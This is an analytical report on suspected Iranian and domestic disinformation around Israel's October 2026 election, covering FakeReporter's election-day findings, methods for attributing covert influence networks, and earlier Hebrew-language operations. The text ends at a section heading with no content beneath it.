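# Suspected Iranian interference online on Israel's election day, October 2026

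## The 2026 election and how covert campaigns are traced to a state

Israel held a general election on 27 October 2026. The next day FakeReporter, an Israeli non-profit that investigates malicious activity online, published a report on false material that had spread during voting. Much of the material came from Israelis, but FakeReporter said some showed signs of Iranian involvement. The suspected activity is an influence operation, an organised attempt to sway the public while hiding who is behind it. Assessing the suspicion requires some background on the election and on those who raised it, but mostly an understanding of how investigators trace suspicious accounts to a government.

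Voters chose the 120 members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, where 61 seats make a majority. The main contest was between the bloc of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's longest-serving prime minister, and an opposition whose leading candidate was Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief with a new party, Yashar. Netanyahu's party, Likud, came first with 27 seats and Yashar second with 21, on a turnout of 77.9 per cent, according to Israel National News' *Final election results released* (2026). The outgoing coalition took 53 seats and the opposition bloc 48, so neither had a majority. The Arab parties, which Globes' *Count complete* (2026) lists separately from both, rose from ten seats to 19.

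After an Israeli election, the president consults the party leaders and asks one member of the Knesset to try to form a government, as Lead Stories' *Gadi Eisenkot Was NOT Declared New Israel PM* (2026) explains. President Isaac Herzog gave Eisenkot the first attempt. On 6 December, three hours before his mandate expired, Eisenkot told Herzog that he would bring a government before the Knesset. He then had a week to win its approval, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel's Eisenkot says he can unseat Netanyahu after down-to-wire talks* (2026), and Netanyahu remained in office in the meantime. In the week of the election, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, opened an inquiry into suspected election manipulation. Globes reported that this allegation concerned Qatari interference, not Iranian.

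Before the election, in late February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, eight months after an earlier round of fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. *Israel*, an article by FakeReporter's team for the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), describes how millions of Israelis turned to messaging apps for news of missile launches, with some Telegram channels passing half a million subscribers. The team identified at least five foreign networks, or sets of accounts under common control, that pushed pro-Iranian messages in Hebrew during the war. Iran therefore had a motive to interfere in October, and pro-Iranian operators had recent practice in Hebrew. This makes the suspicion plausible but is not evidence of what happened on election day.

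### FakeReporter

FakeReporter launched in 2020. Achiya Schatz, a co-founder, had reported a far-right mob's attack at a protest, and the police asked for hard drives holding footage that anyone could watch online. New Israel Fund's *Learnings from our event with Fake Reporter* says this convinced Schatz that the police could not handle digital threats. Schatz and other activists set up FakeReporter as a joint venture of three groups that the fund already supported: Mehazkim, Active Info and Citizens' HQ. It later became an independent charity with seed money from the fund, which finances civil society groups in Israel.

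Anyone can report a suspicious post or account to FakeReporter, and volunteers and professionals sort the reports. Trained investigators then examine the promising cases, publish their conclusions and report the posts to the technology companies, as Michigan Public (2023) described during the Gaza war. The organisation has been small for most of its history. BuzzFeed's *Online Hate Becomes Real-World Violence In Israel–Palestine* (2021) put it at about ten researchers, activists and online investigators, largely volunteers. In All Israel News' *Watchdog warns foreign-run social media accounts seek to influence Israeli election*, its chief executive, Nir Rozen, warns of foreign "sleeper cells", accounts made to look like those of ordinary Israelis until their operators need them. FakeReporter sent that warning to every member of the Knesset.

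In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's interview *The basis for democratic discourse in the age of social media*, one of FakeReporter's founders describes earlier work campaigning for a progressive agenda. The New Israel Fund, which funds the group, has a similar reputation. Readers on the Israeli right may discount the group's findings for that reason, but its work is better judged by cases that outsiders could check. For instance, FakeReporter exposed an operation that posed as a right-wing ultra-Orthodox association, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, then confirmed to the BBC that the operators were Iranian. One confirmed case doesn't prove the group's other findings, but it does show that the group can get this kind of judgement right without access to a platform's internal data.

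### How investigators reach an attribution

Attribution is the judgement about who runs a network, and it should come with a stated degree of confidence. The most useful criteria for Israel come from *Foreign Interference and Iranian Influence on Social Networks in Israel* (Orpaz and Siman-Tov, 2024), a study for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv that examined operations on Israeli social media from 2020 to 2022. The criteria distinguish between whether an account is fake, whether it is foreign and whether it is Iranian, which press reports tend to conflate.

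A fake account is one whose stated identity is invented or hides the real operator. Investigators often start with the profile photograph, which may be a stock image, a stranger's picture or an AI-generated image. They also look for posts copied from journalists or popular users, the same reply pasted under many people's posts, and usernames that follow a fixed pattern. Other signs are membership of dozens of political Facebook groups and an unusual ratio of followers to accounts followed. Orpaz and Siman-Tov warn that no single trait is enough to identify a fake account. That seems right, because many real people use a borrowed picture and join many groups.

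Investigators next look for other accounts run by the same operator. They compare creation dates, wording and hours of activity, and they trace who follows whom, since operators tend to make their accounts boost one another. Before the 2022 election, 40 Twitter accounts were found to have been opened on the same day, all with photographs of men who worked for the estate agency RE/MAX. Such a match is not chance, but it does not show who was responsible. Fakery and coordination are not in themselves evidence of a foreign operation, because Israelis can open accounts in bulk too. Orpaz and Siman-Tov point out that Israeli law did not prohibit the trade in fake profiles, so a shared creation date may lead investigators to the seller of the accounts and not to the buyer. During the 2026 campaign, FakeReporter exposed an AI-powered bot network campaigning for the far-right leader Itamar Ben-Gvir,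 according to Newsroom America's *Reuters Institute Highlights Israeli Watchdog Tracking AI Bots and Conspiracy Theories* (2026).

To trace a campaign to a state, investigators have relied heavily on language. Language mistakes show up in operators' original posts and private chats, because text copied from real Israelis will be in good Hebrew. A reversed question mark (؟) suggests an Arabic or Persian keyboard, but it is weaker evidence of foreign origin than it might seem, because Arabic is the first language of many Israeli citizens. Other signs on the INSS list are a phone number from outside Israel, a clock in a screenshot that does not match Israeli time, and a platform's statement that the operators are abroad. The list also includes repetitive posts on divisive subjects, which are weak evidence at best because Israelis also write many such posts.

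Regular posting hours are better evidence of paid work than of where the work is done. Activity in regular blocks, like shifts, suggests that running the accounts is someone's job. But in winter Iran is only an hour and a half ahead of Israel, so office hours in Tehran and Tel Aviv overlap almost entirely. A visible clock is stronger evidence of location, because Iran's offset from universal time includes a half-hour that few countries share.

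Orpaz and Siman-Tov look for stronger evidence before identifying an operator as Iranian with high confidence: a device set to Iran's time zone or a Persian interface, Hebrew mistakes that a linguist recognises as those of a Persian speaker, or confirmation from a platform. One early case had several of these signs. In December 2020 the team that later became FakeReporter began to receive reports that a stranger had joined protesters' WhatsApp groups and was asking for photographs of demonstrations. The stranger wrote broken Hebrew with reversed question marks, sent screenshots from a phone with a Persian interface, and kept a clock an hour and a half ahead of Israel's. Each clue has another possible explanation, and a determined forger could fake them all, but the forger would have to want to frame Iran and keep up the act through long private conversations.

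A network's technical infrastructure provides a different kind of evidence. Domain registrations include dates and sometimes names. In the same 2020 case, someone acquired three web domains in November with names close to that of a real protest movement. This showed planning but not nationality. Platforms can see much more than outsiders can. When Facebook removed another network imitating the same movement, it found links to entities connected with EITRC, a Tehran IT company, even though the operators had tried to hide their identities.

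Investigators also check whether a new account shares a phone number, domain, logo or Telegram channel with a network already traced to Iran. If it does, they attribute the new account to Iran as well. This saves a lot of work and is often sound, because reusing assets is easier and cheaper for operators than building new ones, but any mistake in the earlier attribution carries over to the new one. A shared phone number or server is stronger evidence than a shared logo, because anyone can copy a logo, while control of a number or server is hard to fake.

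Orpaz and Siman-Tov note that operators kept up posts for months across several platforms, and argue that this much effort suggests the Iranian state and not just Iranians. This is the weakest part of their argument. They themselves report that Graphika, a firm that analyses social media, found that the operators of the network with the Tehran links had spent very little on it. Some profile pictures still bore the watermark of the Getty photo agency, and some accounts with Hebrew names had pictures of women in hijab. So an operation can be cheap even when there is good evidence that it is Iranian in origin. An operation that looks expensive also no longer needs a state's budget. In the interview that Newsroom America summarised, Schatz said that AI now lets campaigns scale easily because nobody has to write each message.

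AI weakens the language test as well. Orpaz and Siman-Tov expected in 2024 that some of their warning signs would disappear as the technology improved, and broken Hebrew is probably one of them. A mistake typical of Persian speakers is still a clue in 2026, but investigators can now infer almost nothing about an operator's origin from clean Hebrew.

All of this is limited by what the two researchers call a "glass ceiling" for civil society. Without help from a platform or a security agency, outsiders could seldom be certain that an operation was foreign. The exceptions in the study were cases where somebody had been in direct contact with the operators. The researchers still infer that Iran was behind most of the operations they studied. That inference is compatible with the limit only if it is a statement of probability about the whole group, not a proven claim about each network.

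### Sixteen days of silence

Sometimes an outside event does the investigators' work for them. Cyabra, a Tel Aviv company that sells disinformation detection, said it had found 1,300 fake profiles on X posing as British users and arguing about Scottish independence, Brexit and the decay of British institutions. As The Forward's *When Iran’s internet went down during its war with Israel* reports, the profiles became active in May 2025, stopped when Israel struck Iran on 13 June, and stayed silent for 16 days. They came back after Iran's communications did. Now they mocked Western leaders and praised Iran, and one persona, "Alisa Stewart", held up Iranian unity as a model for breaking with the British monarchy. (A persona is the invented identity that a fake account presents.)

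Cyabra judged about 26 per cent of 5,083 accounts in the Scottish independence debate to be fake, which comes to roughly 1,320 and is presumably the same group. It credited them with over 3,000 posts and 224 million views. That is between two and three posts per account, or more if the count leaves out replies. On these figures, a 16-day silence from a typical account would be unremarkable. But if the posting began at the start of May, the group as a whole was averaging about 70 posts a day by 13 June and should have produced more than a thousand in 16 days, so ordinary fluctuation does not explain why it produced none.

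However, the strength of this evidence depends on how Cyabra drew up its list of accounts. According to The Forward, the scale and uniformity of the network became clear only when it went silent. If the analysts used the silence to decide which accounts belonged, it cannot also serve as proof, because any accounts chosen for going quiet will have gone quiet. A clean test would fix the list using data from before 13 June and then check whether those accounts went silent. Cyabra also cites clusters of engagement, linguistic patterns and odd behaviour, which may well have been enough to fix the list in advance, but it is not clear from the article whether Cyabra did so.

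If the list was sound, the silence makes it very likely that the accounts depended on people or equipment in Iran, whether the operators lost their connection, left their offices or were ordered to stop. But a national internet failure cuts off everybody, including private contractors and enthusiasts, so the silence alone does not show that the operators worked for the state. Their location also does not establish who gave the orders. Philip Ingram, a former British military intelligence officer, told the Daily Mail he believed Russia had coordinated much of the campaign. The change of tone afterwards fits Iranian control, but sympathisers would have written similar things after that war.

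Dan Brahmy, Cyabra's chief executive, called the blackout and the drop in activity "definitive indicators of centralized command and control". Even if he is right, evidence of coordination does not identify a government. Cyabra is also a for-profit company with an interest in striking findings, and The Forward reports no confirmation from X. On this evidence, the accounts were probably operated from Iran. It is a reasonable guess that the Iranian state operated them, but the drop in activity is not enough to establish that.

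### "Signs of involvement", "linked to" and "run by"

These phrases have no standard definitions, and journalists use them interchangeably, but they imply different amounts of evidence. "Signs of Iranian involvement" means that some features of the material match what Iranian operators are known to do, such as a characteristic error or a favourite theme. Those features can be present even if Iran was not involved. FakeReporter used this wording for part of the election-day material.

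"Linked to" should mean that there is a specific connection, such as a shared phone number or close coordination with a network that investigators have already traced to Iran, but it doesn't specify what the connection is. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August on an account named "Daniel Omer", which had posted a picture of Netanyahu and his wife Sara with a caption promising them the end of the Ceausescus, the Romanian ruling couple whom soldiers shot in 1989. Netanyahu's supporters spread the post widely as proof of incitement against him. FakeReporter said the account "appeared to be linked" to an Iranian influence operation. Both "appeared" and "linked" are hedges worth keeping when repeating the claim.

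Saying that an account is "run by" someone is a claim about who controls it, and it requires a platform's internal data, intelligence, or a revealing mistake by the operator. Meta's confirmation in the ultra-Orthodox case is enough to attribute the activity to Iranian operators, but not necessarily to the Iranian government. Ynet's *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns* uses "Iranian-run" for a lawmaker's fan group that stayed online despite repeated alerts to Meta. A reader can't tell from that label alone which of these kinds of evidence supports it.

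These phrases do not describe the people who pass the material on. In the IWPR article, FakeReporter's team says that influential pro-government Israelis amplified posts from foreign networks because the posts made their domestic opponents look bad, not because these Israelis were Iranian agents. The team told some of them where the material came from, and they did not care much.

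## What FakeReporter found on election day, and what it linked to Iran

Kahan (2026) lists three main findings from FakeReporter's report: "network infrastructure linked to Iran", AI-generated pictures that the prime minister circulated, and the use of the likeness of Shiri Bibas, an Israeli hostage who died in Gaza. Ynet published the article, *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו* ("Queues that never existed, ballots that nobody spoiled"), on the day the report came out. The summary under the headline mentions only a "suspicion" of Iranian interference.

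The phrase is vaguer in Hebrew than in English. *Tashtit*, the word for infrastructure, can mean servers, domains and phone numbers, but Israeli security agencies also use it for a group of people, as when the Shin Bet announces that it has broken up a "terror infrastructure". So FakeReporter may have traced something technical to Iran, or found a set of accounts that it believed to be Iranian, which would usually be weaker evidence.

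It is unclear which accounts or channels belonged to this infrastructure, what connected them to Iran, what they posted on election day, whether any of it was AI-generated, and how confident FakeReporter is. Until the connection to Iran is known, "suspicion" is a more accurate word than "linked".

The day before the election, *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say* (Rad, 2026) described accounts from networks that investigators already knew about, and the Shin Bet had acted to remove fake accounts on 22 October. This earlier activity is no guide to what FakeReporter saw on election day, because operators who lose their accounts may come back with different ones or not at all. Rad also reported researchers' warning that the riskiest period might come after the polls closed, and a study of election-day material would largely miss that period.

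### Shiri Bibas's likeness

Militants abducted Shiri Bibas and her two small sons from Kibbutz Nir Oz on 7 October 2023. Israel says their captors murdered all three. Their bodies were returned to Israel in February 2025. Their faces are among the best known in Israel and the most painful to see in a campaign.

It is not clear who used her likeness on election day. Kahan's list of findings puts the Bibas material just before the Iranian infrastructure, so a hurried reader could take them for one item. The summary under the headline instead groups the material with the posts that Netanyahu shared, but neither placement shows who was responsible.

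Motive does little to identify the source either. An Israeli opponent of the government could use Bibas to reproach it for the hostages who did not come home alive, and a supporter could use her to stir up anger at Arab parties. A foreign operator might want to do either. The form of the material is also uncertain, because the Hebrew word for "likeness" could refer to a real photograph, an AI-generated picture or the persona of a fake account. For now, the Bibas material therefore cannot be grouped with either the Iranian finding or the domestic ones.

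### Three million views

FakeReporter put the false posts' combined views at more than 3 million. The value of that figure as evidence about election day depends partly on how the posts were chosen. If FakeReporter started with posts the public sent in, as it usually does, the total covers only what people noticed and objected to, not all the falsehood in circulation.

Such a catalogue would lean towards large public accounts, because a false message in a private WhatsApp group is much less likely to reach a watchdog and has no public view count to add to the total. It would mostly miss covert operators who work in closed groups, as the stranger in the protesters' groups did in 2020. It could also lean politically. The politicians and media figures whom Kahan names as spreading false claims are all on the right. That may be an accurate picture of the day, but people who send tips to an organisation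 with progressive roots are probably quicker to spot a false post from Likud than one from their own side.

Views are also a weak measure of influence. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether the user believes the post or scrolls past it, and even if they live abroad and have no vote. One person can add several views. The count also keeps rising after fact-checkers have exposed a post, in part because people go to look at it. Three million views could therefore come from far fewer people, and the number of voters who changed their plans is unknown.

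Of the more than 3 million views FakeReporter counted, more than 2 million were of one post by Netanyahu with the picture of a crowded polling station. Another post, about spoiled ballots, had hundreds of thousands. If the total was less than 4 million, those two posts accounted for over half of it. If the figures are close to their minimums, about 800,000 views or fewer remain for everything else, including the Bibas material and whatever FakeReporter linked to Iran. The Iranian part therefore had a small share of the audience that FakeReporter measured, though it may have had another audience in places where nobody counts views.

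### The crowd at the polling station

Netanyahu's most-viewed post shared a report from Channel 14, a right-wing television channel that supports him, about unusual crowding at polling stations in Arab towns. The accompanying picture appeared to show a crowd of voters in Sakhnin, an Arab town in Galilee. FakeReporter's researchers concluded that the picture was AI-generated. Almog Cohen, a lawmaker in the governing coalition, and the broadcaster Yinon Magal were among those who helped spread the post.

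Kahan introduces this episode as the AI version of "the Arabs are flocking". The phrase alludes to election day in 2015, when Netanyahu warned in a video that Arab voters were heading to the polls in droves and that left-wing groups were bringing them in buses. He made a similar appeal in 2026, when a post on his account called the moment an emergency and contrasted higher than usual Arab turnout with low turnout among right-wing voters. Israelis call this kind of appeal a "gevalt" campaign, after the Yiddish cry of alarm. The candidate claims to be losing so that complacent supporters will vote.

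The Joint List, an alliance of Arab parties, challenged the picture more than five hours before the polls closed. Middle East Monitor published *Arab alliance accuses Netanyahu of using fake image to exaggerate voter turnout* (2026) at 4.47 p.m. Israeli time. The alliance had an obvious interest in the matter, but a BBC investigation also found that Netanyahu had used fake pictures to warn of heavy voting for the Arab parties, according to Sky News Arabia's *نتنياهو يستخدم "صورا مزيفة" للتحذير من إقبال الناخبين العرب* (2026).

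There may have been more than one picture. EconoTimes' *Joint List Says Netanyahu Used AI-Generated Image to Portray Arab Turnout* (2026), which relays the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports that Netanyahu described the crowd as voters outside a polling station in Rahat, a Bedouin city in the southern desert, at the other end of the country from Sakhnin. Netanyahu could have shared two images, or Anadolu could have named the wrong town. Sky News Arabia refers to "pictures" but mentions only Sakhnin in its story's keywords, so it does not settle the question. If there were two, the figure of 2 million views is for the Sakhnin image.

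The fake picture illustrated a claim that was partly true. Ahmad Tibi, a Joint List lawmaker, said in a video that day that turnout in Arab towns was higher than in past elections, but still far below turnout in Jewish towns. Tibi had a reason to stress the gap, since he was trying to get Arab voters to the polls. The other half of Netanyahu's message, low turnout on the right, looks doubtful in hindsight. National turnout was the highest since 1999, according to Central Elections Committee figures carried by Iran Press News (2026), and Netanyahu's bloc won three more seats than the final television polls had given it. The message may still have been true when he posted it, because the alarm may have helped bring out his voters.

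The Joint List warned that the image could make Arab turnout look high enough for some voters to stay at home. The image could therefore have raised turnout on the right and lowered it among Arab citizens, but neither effect has been measured.

Netanyahu also shared a photograph of Tibi beside a bus, in a post about transport for voters and long queues in Arab towns. EconoTimes reports that Tibi had published the photograph days earlier. An old photograph with a new caption was enough to suggest something was happening that day, without any need for AI.

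AI-generated pictures are not always deceptive. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election* (2026) describes one that Netanyahu posted two days before the vote, which showed a nuclear explosion in Tel Aviv and accompanied a warning about Iran. Eisenkot and Yair Golan, another opposition leader, accused him of using fear as an election tactic, but no Israeli would have mistaken the picture for a news photograph. The polling-station image was misleading because it looked like evidence of something happening at that moment.

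It is unclear who generated the polling-station image. Channel 14 could have made it or picked it up from somebody else. It is also unclear whether Netanyahu knew it was fake. He spread a false picture, but calling it disinformation on his part assumes he meant to deceive. Kahan describes the scare over Arab turnout as "orchestrated". That may be right, but political allies often repeat their leader's posts on election day without planning to.

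The Seventh Eye (2026), an Israeli media watchdog, listed 11 "false and illegitimate" narratives that it expected in the campaign, then searched for them in the evening broadcasts of five television channels in June and July. Channel 14 carried more than half of the instances. The Seventh Eye wrote the list itself and is openly hostile to the channel, so the finding needs some care. Some entries are also political positions, such as the view that Netanyahu's trial should be delayed, which a channel that supports him would naturally express more often. Still, the gap is large enough to justify checking a striking Channel 14 report before passing it on.

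### Cash in a truck and a false endorsement

An anonymous Telegram channel with 123,000 followers, whose name means "Israel news without censorship", spread a more elaborate story. It claimed that senior figures in Ra'am, an Islamist party with mainly Arab voters, had brought a truck carrying 8 million shekels in cash to hand out to voters in envelopes. Kahan calls the story a fabrication. The truck is also a slightly odd detail, because 8 million shekels in 200-shekel notes, the largest in circulation, is 40,000 notes, which would fit in a couple of suitcases.

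The follower count shows how many people could have received the story, not how many read it. The channel has a Hebrew name and audience, but its operators may not be Israeli. The story would suit a domestic campaign against Arab parties or a foreign operator who wanted to set Israelis against one another. Because the operators are anonymous, the story is best left unattributed.

An X account called Melukhadim News claimed that Sheikh Mowafaq Tarif had instructed the Druze to vote for Likud. Tarif is the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority. He had once thanked Netanyahu for helping the Druze in Syria, and the account, or whoever first made up the story, presented that old message as an endorsement. Fact-checkers had refuted the claim before election day.

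A false instruction like this may be more useful to a campaign than a general smear, because it gives a particular group a reason to vote a certain way. But many Druze voters could have checked it with people they knew, and there is no evidence of how many believed it. The account's name means "united" and shares a root with "Likud", which suggests that its operators sympathise with the party or want to seem to, but does not identify them.

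### A crumpled ballot slip

Israelis vote on paper. Behind a screen, each voter picks a slip printed with a party's letters and puts it in an envelope, then drops the envelope into the ballot box. Election officials can disqualify a slip that has marks on it, so someone who wanted to hurt a party could in principle damage its slips and hope voters would not notice.

Netanyahu shared a second Channel 14 report, which claimed that somebody was spoiling the ballot slips of right-wing parties. It came with a photograph of a crumpled slip and a call for voters to check theirs. The advice was sensible, but the claim was an accusation against the conduct of the election, and one crumpled slip is very little evidence for it.

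The Central Elections Committee quickly replied that a comprehensive check had found no evidence of systematic spoiling of voting slips. It said staff were dealing with isolated incidents immediately.

The check was probably a review of the complaints that had come in, since officials could hardly have inspected every voting booth in the country within hours. Such a review could miss damage that nobody reported. But a campaign large enough to affect the result should have produced many complaints, especially after the prime minister had asked people to look for damaged slips. The committee's answer is therefore good evidence against an organised effort.

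### "Illogical" turnout

On election day, Netanyahu and his allies treated high Arab turnout as real and urged right-wing voters to match it. By the next day, government supporters were saying that turnout at some Arab polling stations was too high to be genuine. In a post on X on 28 October, FakeReporter warned that they were citing "illogical" figures as proof of fraud, bribery or foreign interference. It named Yair Netanyahu, the prime minister's son, as one of the biggest spreaders of these claims.

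Likud officially took up the accusation. In a statement that Iran Press News published in Persian translation, the party said the Arab lists had stolen the election. It promised to give the police, the Shin Bet and the Central Elections Committee hundreds of pieces of evidence from Arab polling stations, and asked for an investigation.

FakeReporter called the fraud claims unfounded based on the evidence their supporters had offered by then, since it could not have examined every polling station in a day. But there are good reasons to doubt that fraud explains the result. The final polls by Israel's Channels 11, 12 and 13, published on the Friday before the vote, gave the Arab lists 18 or 19 seats, and they won 19. Widespread ballot-stuffing should have pushed them above the forecast, but it was Netanyahu's bloc that beat its forecast.

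The rise from ten seats in 2022 also has plausible explanations. In that election, Balad, one of the Arab parties, narrowly missed the threshold for entering the Knesset, so its votes elected nobody. Part of the increase could come from votes like these now counting towards a seat, and part from the higher turnout that Tibi had described.

None of this rules out fraud at individual stations. The Seventh Eye says that past investigations found no special pattern of vote-rigging in Arab areas, but that doesn't mean nobody there has ever cheated. A high figure at one station is a reason to check that station's records. It can't support a claim that the election was stolen without evidence of enough false votes to change how many seats a party won.

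The accusation was already circulating in Israel months before the election. In May, The Seventh Eye included distrust of Arab polling stations in its list of expected narratives. On 22 June Zvi Sukkot, a lawmaker from the far-right Religious Zionism party, said on the i24 channel that there had been fraud at such stations for years. In the hours of broadcasting that the watchdog examined during June and July, the claim appeared only on i24, and not on Channel 14. Iranian operators could have amplified the claim in October, but they would have been repeating something an elected Israeli politician had already said on television.

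## Investigations of Iranian-linked accounts posing as Israelis before the vote

A covert campaign had claimed once before that an Israeli election was stolen. After the 1 November 2022 vote, about 15 accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Telegram alleged fraud and called a protest outside the prime minister's office for the next day. Orpaz and Siman-Tov found more than a thousand fake accounts following them, apparently to make them look credible. Between then and October 2026, investigators published much more about accounts posing as Israelis. Some of their reports describe the same accounts under different names, and journalists have often been more certain of Iran's involvement than the investigators were.

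### History: Hebrew-language networks from 2020 to 2024

The early networks were small, and most attacked whichever government was in office. In 2020, a network imitating the Black Flags protest movement attacked Netanyahu. It had 12 Facebook accounts, two pages and 307 Instagram accounts, and Facebook connected it to a Tehran company. After Naftali Bennett became prime minister in 2021, about ten new fake accounts attacked him. They joined some 90 Facebook groups, more than half of them for Netanyahu's supporters, and obtained the phone numbers of some real activists.

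The 2022 election is the closest precedent for October 2026. Somebody opened hundreds of Twitter accounts on 17 October 2022, kept them silent until a few days before the vote, then used them to post thousands of calls for a boycott. Most posed as opponents of Netanyahu. On election day, several hundred more accounts, opened on 22 October, tried to discourage voting, partly in Arabic. Twitter removed them that day, after FakeReporter reported them.

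Orpaz and Siman-Tov concluded in 2024 that Iran was behind most of the operations in their study, but gave no specific evidence that it controlled the boycott accounts or the fraud campaign. Siman-Tov was less cautious two years later in The Jerusalem Post's *Foreign influence campaigns threaten trust in Israel's elections*, where he wrote that Iranian actors had tried to suppress the Arab vote in 2022 and had promoted the stolen-election story. He may have seen new evidence, but he cited only his own institute's research.

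The Shin Bet warned in August 2022 that Russia and Iran might amplify divisive rhetoric and false information. In June 2023 it disclosed Iranian activity on Israeli social media that aimed to deepen divisions across the political spectrum. Recorded Future's *Iran-Aligned Emerald Divide Influence Campaign Evolves to Exploit Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2024) recounts both statements and examines the Emerald Divide campaign in detail.

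Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, calls this campaign Emerald Divide and dates its start to 2021. It counted more than 16 accounts, mostly on Telegram and Instagram, and found seven main ones still active in 2024. The operators took both sides of each argument. Fake rabbis condemned gay people, while other personas defended gay rights and attacked the ultra-Orthodox. In 2023, when Netanyahu's plan to overhaul the courts divided the country, a channel called No Voice opposed the plan and another called The Hunters supported it. A channel named Jewish Fist posed as a far-right group.

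The evidence for Iranian involvement is stronger here than in most cases. The Shin Bet attributed Jewish Fist to Iran's security services, and Microsoft attributed No Voice, The Hunters and one other account to a group it considered a likely Iranian state actor. FakeReporter noticed that No Voice's Instagram page had originally given its location as Iran. This is strong evidence if Instagram determined the location from the operators' connection, but much weaker if the operators entered it themselves, which would be rather strange. Recorded Future went only as far as "likely aligned with Iran".

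These attributions are not fully independent. Recorded Future drew on the Shin Bet's disclosures and on work by FakeReporter that Haaretz had published in December 2023, so Emerald Divide, Microsoft's "Storm-1364" and FakeReporter's 2023 network overlap heavily. Recorded Future also judged at least 250 of the 792 followers of Jewish Fist's Instagram account to be fake, and 243 of those dated from November and December 2023. Five English first names appeared eight times each, including Hazel and Colton, which is an unlikely name for an Israeli. These accounts look more like followers added to inflate the count, possibly bought from a commercial seller, than like more accounts posing as Israelis.

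*A Year of Meming Dangerously* (Ben Am, 2025) attributes to the same campaign a Telegram channel called Tears of War, which posted about dead soldiers and hostages. Its operators paid an Israeli influencer, Daniel Amram, about 800 shekels ($220) a post to promote it to his 378,000 followers. Amram did not know who the customer was. Israel National News reported that personas from the channel, including "Deborah" and "Noa", advertised jobs to Israelis on casual work sites. *Iranian Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference During the Swords of Iron War* (Yasur and Citrinowicz, 2024) describes the hostages, demoralisation and incitement against Arab citizens as regular themes of Iranian operations during the Gaza war.

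Ben Am wrote for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran. He uses "Iranian" broadly, and applies it to two fake news outlets from 2024, Dofek TV and Israel in a Minute. Meta tied both to operators in Lebanon with connections to LuaLua TV, a pro-Hezbollah outlet, but did not directly attribute them to Iran. Ben Am infers that the Iranian regime controlled or guided them. This is plausible, since Hezbollah depends on Iran for much of its money and weapons, but Hezbollah also has its own reasons to demoralise Israelis.

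### Sixty profiles with new names

FakeReporter also identified about 60 profiles, mostly on Facebook, that had published more than 18,000 posts. The profiles encouraged violent street protests and refusal of military service, and stirred up hostility toward the ultra-Orthodox. FakeReporter said in Ynet's *Iranian social media bots resurface, sowing discord in Israeli society* that the profiles had returned under new names after a break of some months.

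The 60 profiles returned almost 22 months before the vote, well before the election campaign. JNS's *Fake accounts run by Iran seek to sow discord among Israelis* dates the Ynet article to 1 January. The year must be 2025, because Ynet treated Defence Minister Yoav Gallant's dismissal in November 2024 as recent and quoted Achiya Schatz as FakeReporter's chief executive, a post Nir Rozen held by the end of 2025.

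There is good evidence that the old and new profiles were the same. The operators had locked or deactivated some, deleted photographs and changed names, but they left the earlier posts in place. "Daniel Oz" became "David Abraham", with about 800 friends. "Maya Lee" became "Maya Lipschitz", still with a photograph of a Canadian high-school student. "Aliza Ariel", which also came back, had 6,000 followers. Operators have good reason to keep old accounts, because a history and a long list of real friends take months to build.

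The evidence that Iran ran the accounts is weaker. Ynet called the operators Iranian, but in the remarks it quoted, Schatz spoke only of "foreign elements". JNS, which mostly retold Ynet's story, described the accounts as "run by Iran" in its headline. The strongest published clue is that a persona named "Rebecca Elia" invited people to a Telegram group called Patriotic Israelis, where Iranian propaganda appeared beside comments from real Israelis. Other profiles shared Hamas and Hezbollah videos. Both suggest sympathy with Iran's side, but people outside Iran also had reasons to share such material. A grammatical mistake in Aliza Ariel's tagline suggests that the writer was not a native Hebrew speaker, but it does not show what the writer's native language was.

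FakeReporter may have withheld better evidence because operators read these exposures and correct their mistakes. On the public evidence, the claim that the accounts were foreign is well supported, and they were probably Iranian.

Ben Am describes an earlier report, almost certainly on the same network. FakeReporter and Ynet exposed a cluster of accounts on Facebook, X and Instagram that was active in more than 1,200 Israeli Facebook groups and posted in Hebrew, English, Russian, Spanish and Amharic. Ben Am cites a Ynet article of 8 December 2024. If this was the same network, its break of several months can't have been a response to that article, which appeared less than four weeks before Ynet reported the profiles' return.

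### Volunteers with Hebrew names

During the war of June 2025, according to Ben Am, a network called Car Online publicly asked Iranians to open X accounts in Israeli names and post demoralising messages. It gave them lists of Hebrew names and guides to writing Hebrew posts with ChatGPT.

A volunteer who followed those instructions at home in Isfahan would have a Persian phone interface and a clock on Iranian time, which are among the best signs investigators have of an account's origin. The account would be Iranian and part of an organised campaign, but its owner might never have dealt with an official. Ben Am does not say how many people joined, so Car Online may have produced very few accounts. Still, proof that an account's owner is in Iran is now weaker evidence of state involvement than it was in 2020.

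### A lawmaker's fan group

FakeReporter's "sleeper cells" letter to the Knesset in December 2025 drew on the example of a Facebook fan group for Naama Lazimi, a lawmaker from the left-wing Democrats party. Lazimi had become suspicious of the group and asked FakeReporter to look into it. According to Ynet, FakeReporter found that an Iranian operator posing as an Israeli had created and run the group, which had thousands of Israeli members.

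The Lazimi group is a poor example of a sleeper cell because it regularly posted inflammatory content meant to radicalise her supporters. "Mothers Cook Together" better illustrates how a group could build trust first. Levaton's *AI tools supercharge foreign influence campaigns targeting Israelis on social media* describes it as having thousands of members and a feed full of recipes. The group imitated a popular Facebook group and belonged to a network that used AI-generated content to target voters. Levaton presents this as foreign influence, which is a weaker claim than Iranian influence.

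A few days after the letter, on 19 December, FakeReporter exposed a suspected Iranian operation in Arabic. FDD's *Iranian Influence Operation Targeting Israeli Arabs Exposed* (2025) describes false organisations and accounts that posted contentious political material for Israel's Arab citizens. They persuaded real politicians, journalists and civil society groups to pass on their messages without knowing who was behind them. The operation is relevant to the October vote because so many of the election-day falsehoods centred on Arab turnout. Investigators who watch only Hebrew accounts would miss the Arabic-language part of any attempt to set Jewish and Arab voters against each other.

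### "Rebecca Elia" in August 2026

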